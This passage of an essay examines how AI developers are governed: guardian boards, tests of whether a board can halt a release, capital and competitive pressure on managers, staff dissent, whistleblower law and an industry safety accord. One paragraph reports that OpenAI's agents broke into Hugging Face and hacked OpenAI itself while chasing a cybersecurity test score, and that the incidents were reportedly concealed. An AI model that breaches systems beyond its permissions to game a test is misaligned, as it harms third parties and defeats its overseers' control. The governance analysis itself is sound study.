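Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but worry they may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals", people who act for society although nobody in society appointed them or can dismiss them. A company can pay a manager for raising profits, but it has no reliable way to measure and reward a benefit to humanity. So guardians may harm investors without helping anyone else. Berle made a similar complaint in 1932 about managers with no enforceable duty, but Fried and Reiter direct theirs at the people supervising the managers.

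Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the firm in 2000, it agreed to leave the firm's social mission and brand integrity to a partly independent board. Unilever chose two of the eleven directors, and the other nine chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open.

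The open conflict began in July 2021, when the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not lawfully sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories, so the company announced that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that line and told NBC so.

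At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The directors' attempt to end the sales had helped make them permanent. The directors sued Unilever twice over the affair and its aftermath.

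In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum then limited the independent directors to nine years of service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman stayed, and the researchers with the strongest reputation for caution, including Murati and Sutskever, eventually left.

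### How much two failures prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests, and two of them had a crisis. They acknowledge that two cases cannot show that guardians always fail. Even Ben & Jerry's went about twenty years without an open conflict before its crisis, and a board that quietly keeps a factory open gets much less attention than one that sues its owner. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

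The boycott's damage to Unilever is hard to measure. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company had also just published disappointing results, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later resigned, but a headline they cite connects his departure with a debacle over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott surely cost Unilever something, but probably much less than the fall in market value suggests.

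Whether OpenAI's board upheld professional norms depends on why it dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter treat the dismissal as at least partly an attempt to protect the mission at investors' expense, but admit that the directors may simply have disliked him. If the directors' stated reason was the real one, they did what any board should do when it cannot trust its chief executive. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis. That is plausible, but perhaps only because such directors would have kept a chief executive they distrusted as long as he made investors money. It is also unclear whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, since Sutskever had doubted Altman's leadership for a year and might have left anyway.

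More importantly, the directors lost both times because they lacked the power to make their decisions last. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever controlled the assets and gave them to the licensee. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop Microsoft from hiring him. The two criticisms are therefore less opposed than they look, since in both cases the directors had the authority to start a dispute but not enough support to prevail. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood the limits of their power.

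The remedies differ. Fried and Reiter favour what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. Anthropic's original design included one. A kill switch would protect investors from a reckless board, but it would also have let OpenAI's investors remove the directors within hours, whether or not the accusation against Altman was true. Someone who cares mainly about the norm would prefer to give guardians better support. For example, other employers could agree not to hire a manager dismissed for misleading his board.

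Fried and Reiter have a stronger argument about accountability. Ben & Jerry's articles called its social mission "nonpartisan", and its listed priorities concerned things like sustainable farming, charitable giving and growth hormones in milk. Mittal and her colleagues stretched this mission to cover one of the most divisive conflicts in the world, and only a court could tell them they had misread it. The guardians of an AI developer have an even vaguer mission. A professional standard would give outsiders some basis for criticizing them, because a guardian who overruled a careful manager would have to explain which accepted practice the manager had neglected.

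Choosing its own successors does not by itself put a board in conflict with investors. The trustees who control Hershey, the chocolate company, do this too, but they need its profits to run a school, so they seldom have a reason to fight its investors. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk is in a similar position. Guardians get into serious conflict when their mission requires them to give up profit, as a norm of restraint sometimes does. Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat the events of 2023, but they think the danger will grow as people nobody can yet identify replace them.

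### A stop that someone has used

Neither criticism explains how an outsider could tell, before a crisis, whether a board can restrain its managers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test: someone controls a system only if they can notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and have something to lose if they fail to. The paper calls for every developer to state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

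An acceptable answer names a person who owns the decision, because responsibility is too easily lost in a committee. It also gives the date the arrangement took effect and a number that others could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it reports a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer. Rosenbacke and colleagues say an untried power to stop something "is a claim, not a fact", so they would rather a company that has done neither admit it than describe a process.

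A company could test its safety committee's power to stop a release with something like a fire drill. Suppose Lund's AI developer is about to release a minor update. The committee orders a halt without warning, and an outside observer records whether the release stops, how long this takes and whether anyone tries to get around the order. The company loses an afternoon of work but learns whether its engineers would obey the committee.

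Rosenbacke and colleagues do not grade individual companies, but the public record allows a rough attempt. OpenAI does fairly well. Its framework makes Altman responsible for releases, although he can delegate a decision to someone who may never be publicly named. An October 2025 agreement confirmed the committee's powers, and Kolter says the committee has used its power and requested two delays. But no independent observer has reported on those delays, and two requests mean little unless we know how many models the committee reviewed or how often a challenge changed a decision.

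Anthropic does worse on the test, at least judging by public information. Its prospectus leaves unclear who decides on a dangerous release. The start date of the Trust's board majority is known, but the majority soon lapsed for several months. Anthropic has no public figure comparable to Kolter's, and no release is known to have been stopped. The Trust may still be the better guardian, because the test measures what a company can demonstrate, not how careful its managers are. Three of the test's four designers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping the records the test requires.

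OpenAI's crisis shows a further difficulty with the test. On that Friday evening in 2023, the directors would have passed most of it, because they were four named people who had just used the greatest power they had. By the following Wednesday they had reversed their decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this by asking whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. A board would also have to show that it could keep to its decision if staff threatened to leave and another company was ready to hire them.

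Anthropic could improve its answer without changing its governance structure, either by describing one occasion when the Trust changed a decision or by saying there has been none.

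## How does the need for capital act on managers who want to hold back?

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for investors in November 2023, but they gave way in five days to a supplier that had invested in the business and to employees who owned shares in it. Managers who want to hold back a model can therefore come under financial pressure even when shareholders cannot vote them out. Their board may dismiss them, or investors may attach conditions to the next round of funding. They may owe suppliers for computing power they leave idle. Their staff may own shares that lose value during a delay, and a rival may use the time to take their customers.

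### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, sets out the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's argument that a listed company can lose its social commitments even if most of its shareholders want to keep them. Hart and Zingales reject Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit, partly because a company can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it. For example, not burning coal is cheaper than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Shareholders who care about clean air may therefore want the company to pollute less, not just to pay them a larger dividend that they could donate. Yet takeovers push listed companies away from social commitments, a process Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

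Suppose Tarn's voluntary safety tests again lower its share price from $40,000 to $36,000, and a bidder who plans to stop the tests offers $38,000 a share. One of the thousand shareholders would give up $10,000 to keep dangerous heaters off the market if the choice were hers alone. But the bidder needs 501 shares, so her decision matters only if exactly 500 of the others accept. If each of them is as likely to accept as to refuse, the chance of this is about 1 in 40, and it is lower if she expects most of them to accept. She therefore feels responsible for at most a fortieth of the harm, or $250 by her own valuation, and she can gain $2,000 by selling, so she and others who think the same way sell.

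A vote on whether to keep the tests would probably have the opposite result. Her $2,000 would also depend on that result, so the small chance of her vote deciding it would reduce her expected gain and the expected harm by the same proportion.

Managers who foresee such a bid can stop the tests themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that boards tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value, so a company may drift toward doing so even without a bidder.

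The proposed remedies for takeovers take power away from shareholders. A founder can write clean conduct into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or set up a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of these, so a hostile bidder could not win control of either board by buying out the investors. If takeovers were the main cause of drift, both companies would be fairly safe from it.

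### Staff and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that neither company is safe, because both guarded against shareholders but then gave large claims on future profits to engineers and cloud providers they could not easily replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell, while a superstakeholder can withdraw something the company needs to operate. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

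Staff and suppliers normally have some interest in caution, because salaried employees want the company to survive and suppliers want it to pay its bills. Being paid in shares weakens that interest, because shareholders gain so much if a risky plan succeeds. AI start-ups paid in shares because they had little cash and banks were unwilling to lend to them. In February 2024 OpenAI employees could sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of a year earlier. During the crisis of November 2023, outside investors were withdrawing from such sales and considering whether to value the shares at zero, so employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

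The chapter acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative, and events in 2026 weaken the argument as a general rule. OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for slower development. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. These people presumably owned valuable shares too. But they were mostly asking for an industry-wide slowdown, which would harm their own company less than slowing down alone.

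Staff can also use their power to make companies more careful. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to get the job.

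One remedy is to tie staff shares to safety. Suppose Lund's AI developer promises each engineer 1,000 shares in three years, but only 500 if one of its models causes a serious accident. The engineers would then have a new reason to hide an accident. Someone also has to decide what counts as serious, and a board that has already drifted might be lenient. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* favors giving that decision to an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust. It also notes that some dangers may appear long after three years, and that few recruits would wait ten years for their pay.

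### Paying for computing power in advance

Anthropic told investors in a confidential prospectus that it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing power. It must pay about 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Five suppliers account for nearly all of the spending.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
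|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Not stated | Only after a default, for most of the leases |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | It must pay any shortfall, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $84.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, for most of it |
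| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract and does not put it right |

The total had grown to roughly $800 billion by the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue would have to more than double to cover those deals. Anthropic also told investors that its revenue depends on launching new models, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*.

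These contracts act on managers much as Jensen hoped debt would. They commit managers to payments based on an earlier bet on growth, even if those managers later decide that the next model is unsafe. Suppliers have less reason to hurry than one might expect. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes an investor who thinks they "capture the most certain returns", because Anthropic pays them either way. The contracts move the risk of a delay from suppliers to managers, although suppliers who also own Anthropic shares keep some of it.

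The need for capital puts less pressure on managers who want to delay for only a few weeks. Six weeks of capacity under the five largest deals would cost about $12 billion, but Anthropic would not have to waste that capacity if it postponed a training run. The company says that customers want more computing power than it has, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving them. Chips freed from training could therefore earn money by serving customers, as long as they suit that work. Holding back a finished model is more expensive, because customers would have paid for it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company also had $131 billion on hand. Its managers could afford to wait for a few months, but probably not for years if revenue had stopped growing.

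New money can also come with conditions. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer, but it can still reward Anthropic for expanding. None of the published conditions rewards Anthropic for being careful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also control access to many customers, since 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. Anthropic warned investors that these companies, which also compete with it, have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

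Competitors without a stake in a company put pressure on it too. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models. A company that waits six weeks may therefore lose much of its lead. It might lose customers and also fall behind in research, because a developer with a better model can use it to speed up work on the next one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

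### What six weeks might cost two managers

The following example is an illustration. It uses Dario Amodei's real shareholding and Anthropic's real share price, but the other figures are invented.

Suppose two managers, each running a company like Anthropic, are about to release a model. Other managers in their position would insist on six more weeks of tests, and the delay would lower the share price by 2%. One is Amodei, who owns 240.6 million shares and has pledged 80% of them to charity, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. The other is Peter Lund, a hired chief executive with 1 million shares. The delay would make Lund's board 3 percentage points more likely to dismiss him, and dismissal would cost him $100 million in future pay.

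| | Lund, hired | Amodei, founder |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares he will keep, at $106.45 each | $106 million | $5.1 billion |
| Loss if the price falls by 2% | $2.1 million | $102 million |
| Average loss from the added risk of dismissal | $3 million | Close to zero |
| Total cost of waiting | $5.1 million | $102 million |
| Later earnings that depend on his peers' respect | $50 million | Very little that he needs |

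If Lund releases the model early, he risks his standing with his peers and the $50 million of later work that depends on it. He is better off waiting if the release would give him more than about a 1 in 10 chance of losing that work. Mild disapproval would probably not change his decision, but a profession that regularly excluded people for releasing models early could.

Amodei would lose twenty times as many dollars as Lund, but he would still have about $5 billion, so the loss may matter less to him than $5.1 million does to Lund. His board is also unlikely to dismiss him for being careful, because the Trust chooses most of its members. He is therefore free to follow the norm. But his peers cannot make him follow it by threatening his chances of getting another job, because he doesn't need one.

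A longer delay changes the result for Lund. Suppose that waiting six months would lower the share price by 20% and make his dismissal 30 percentage points more likely. Waiting would then cost him about $51 million, more than the value of all the later work his peers could deny him. Even if they were certain to exclude him, he would not have enough financial reason to wait. A norm backed only by professional penalties will therefore work better for short delays than for long ones.

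The 2% fall might also be wrong. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model, its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei's whole holding gained about $3.5 billion. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the rise was due to the delay, but investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster.

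### Where the pressure seems to have won

OpenAI's original investors agreed to cap their profits at a hundred times what they had put in. OpenAI later argued that donations and capped-profit investment could not cover the cost of developing advanced AI. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October and removed the cap.

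The need for capital explains the loss of OpenAI's profit cap better than a change of heart does, since half of a very large investment depended on removing the cap. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the charity in control and put the mission first on questions of safety. Managers who wanted to resist investors on those points had the support of state officials, which they did not have on the cap.

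Competition seems to have weakened the companies' published safety policies. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. In February 2026 Anthropic also made its promise to pause depend on what competitors had released. Version 3.0 of its policy states that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

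Such clauses address a problem Heath's rule also faced, which is that waiting may protect hardly anyone if a rival goes ahead. But if every developer may relax its rules after a rival does, the least careful serious competitor can set the standard for all. These promises also weaken under competition, when a professional norm is most needed. Self-interest and competition explain the revisions better than a norm does, even if the managers who wrote them were sincere.

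Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. That is a small share for a company founded on safety, but it is hard to interpret because one week is a small sample and some safety research needs people more than computing power.

### Costs that managers accepted

In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Ma reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) that Altman thought it would be an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety". He also wanted to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in shareholders' interest. A listing would probably have made that harder, so the decision to wait is at least consistent with a norm of restraint.

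Self-interest explains the timing better. OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after SpaceX's shares jumped on listing and then quickly fell. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would be a public company in 2027, but left open an earlier date. She also said the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman gave up little by postponing a share sale that the company did not need and that might have gone badly.

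In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The agents had also hacked OpenAI itself, and outside researchers later found further incidents that they say the company had known about and kept quiet, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI needed to secure its own systems and was under close public scrutiny, which largely explains the pause without a professional norm. If the researchers are right that OpenAI concealed incidents, it also broke any norm of candour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that safety required something more predictable than ad hoc decisions. Under a working norm,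 managers would have known in advance which findings required a pause.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better candidate, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in releasing models, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a difficult time to disappoint investors, because the company's valuation had fallen to around $1.3 trillion after reaching $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

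The delay to training will probably slow AI only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Eli Lifland, who reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because research continues during the delay, and when training begins in January, Anthropic can use whatever it discovered in December.

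Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. In that case, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

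Tech Trenches is more sceptical. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic originally planned to start pretraining or when it starts, and the company released several new models on schedule that autumn. Its October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that Anthropic was presenting old news as leadership, but accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour, because before it sold investors shares, it told them about the delay and warned them that safety measures could reduce its revenue.

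Self-interest probably explains part of the delay. Anthropic used the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and a thief who copied them would have the company's most valuable asset. Careful practices also help it recruit. But these reasons don't fully explain why it moved senior technical staff away from work on new models, so a norm may have made some difference. More broadly, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

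Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its model Mythos from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. The company shared Mythos with partners so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers did. It may also have feared blame for an attack, but four months is a long time to keep a finished product from most customers, and a norm against releasing a dangerous tool plausibly also played a part.

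The clearest refusal was of a customer's demand. *Anthropic files for IPO* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused. The dispute was over Anthropic's bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

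Outside pressure cannot explain Anthropic's refusal, because the government was pushing the other way. Anthropic may have expected the refusal to please its staff and other customers, but it could not be sure that this would make up for angering its own government, so something like a norm best explains the decision. The bans were still company policy under the test of who can release managers from a rule, because Anthropic could have dropped them itself. Investors did not punish the company much, and they valued it at $965 billion in May. Its managers resisted a powerful customer while private capital was plentiful, which is easier than resisting the investors themselves.

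### Investors who want more caution

Investors sometimes have reason to favor caution over speed. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research argues that investors should worry about how misbehaving models could affect a company's ability to grow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic has also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Shareholders would bear those damages first. A pension fund that owns part of every large company has a further reason for caution, because a model that shut down banks and hospitals would also reduce the value of the fund's other shares. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they will usually want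 less caution than the people who would suffer the rest of the harm.

Shareholders can ask for more caution by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. American companies usually treat the result as advice, and founders can defeat most such proposals at AI developers. With the votes that Mark Zuckerberg held at Meta in October 2026, a proposal that he opposed would fail with 39.4% even if every other shareholder supported it. A result of 20% would therefore mean that about half of the outside votes had gone in favour, even though it would look like a heavy defeat. A low result at Alphabet or Anthropic could also occur despite strong outside support, because founders hold most of the votes there too. At Microsoft, a proposal could pass if the large funds supported it, though such funds have usually voted with management.

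Investors could have more influence by tying the terms of their funding to caution. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes two ways to do this with debt. One is a loan that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. The other is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose a loan of the second kind to Tarn would become 250 new shares if Lund stopped the safety tests. The existing shareholders' stake would then fall from all of the company to four-fifths, which would give them a reason to leave the tests alone.

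Few investors may want to lend on such terms. The chapter described this as the main obstacle for start-ups, which raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions and cannot reach ordinary savers who might accept a lower return for the sake of safety. Anthropic can reach those savers now that it is listed, and it raised $81 billion from the public in November 2026. But it has about $800 billion of computing power to pay for, so it would need a great many such savers to make much difference.

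## What could give norms for AI managers force?

Few investors will penalize a manager for releasing a model too early, so a norm of restraint at AI developers needs someone else to enforce it. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt noted that dozens of companies, governments and research groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medicine. Doctors can work with vague principles because they share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty. They also have a long record of good practice, tested ways of applying the principles, and courts and licensing boards that punish breaches. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked all of these. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional software developers, and found that telling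 them to consider their professional association's code made no observable difference to their decisions.

Since then, more has changed for companies than for the people who run them. Developers have better tests for dangerous models, and California and the European Union can fine a company that breaks their rules. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but nobody needs a licence to train or release one.

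### Staff who object

A chief executive cannot build a model alone, so his researchers are the first people who can refuse him. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that these researchers have unusual power because so few people can do their work. It reports one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023, but to bring back a chief executive whom the board had accused of a lack of candour.

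Dissent in 2026 mostly took weaker forms. In February, Axios (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning of growing dangers, and that some had quit in protest. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Another Fortune (2026) report that week, on a resignation from Anthropic, included the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." It also said that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

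On 24 November Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted training to stop. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report did not name these employees. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

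Someone who resigns deprives the company of a specialist but can no longer see from the inside what it does next. Brookings concedes that others, often with similar ideas, will replace those who leave, and that executives still control the budgets. Nothing comparable to the mass resignation threat of 2023 has happened in support of greater caution.

The largest joint action was the July staff petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and the total later reached 1,224. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. thezvi emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. A professional norm needs a shared worry, and the petition is good evidence that people at competing firms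 have one. But no signer promised to do anything, so none could break a promise. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Dario Amodei also signed, and staff can hardly use a petition to restrain a chief executive who has signed it.

Researchers' power may also be shrinking. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If models take over more of the research, a company will lose less when its researchers walk out.

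### Telling someone outside

An employee who stays can report a danger instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting one to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways.

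Suppose a safety researcher at Peter Lund's AI developer finds that a new model might attack hospitals on its own. SB 53 would protect her if she told the attorney general, but not if she went straight to a newspaper. It would not protect a colleague in sales who found the same thing, because this part of the act covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks. Nor would it cover a report of a fault like the one in Tarn's heater, which might poison one family at a time, because the harm would be too small. Other California law protects employees more widely when they report something they believe is illegal, but a dangerous release can be legal.

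SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could help directors who otherwise learn about a model only from the managers who want to release it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If Lund dismissed similar warnings, a director who had read them could ask him why.

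In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a permanent team of internal auditors, who would examine how the company manages its risks and report to the board independently of senior managers. Most listed companies have such a team, and at an AI developer it could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the team is useful only if its members can recognize bad practices.

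Brookings suggests that staff could go further and elect a director. This director could tell the rest of the board what researchers think, but one vote in seven would rarely decide the outcome. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, and found no effect even on wages, which presumably mattered a lot to workers. A director elected by staff might also vote for speed if most of the staff who voted owned shares.

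### A compact signed by chief executives

Competing managers could instead bind one another. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day.

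On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, requires each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards.

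The accord is closer to a professional code than anything AI managers had before. Named people at competing firms accepted the same rules, and no one company can rewrite them for the others. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nobody can bring a complaint under it, and a manager who ignores it loses at most some respect. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the four requirements don't specify how dangerous a model must be before its managers have to stop. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, fits the theory of the professional manager better than any of the others.

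OpenAI proposed something more definite in November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A numerical limit would at least let outsiders see a breach. But if Kaplan is right, a manager could comply with the limit and still build a more dangerous model than it was meant to allow.

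In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down. A professional rule can serve both the public and the people who wrote it, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose came first.

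### When a safety rule becomes a cartel

American antitrust law can prohibit such rules for the same reason. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and professions have no general exemption.

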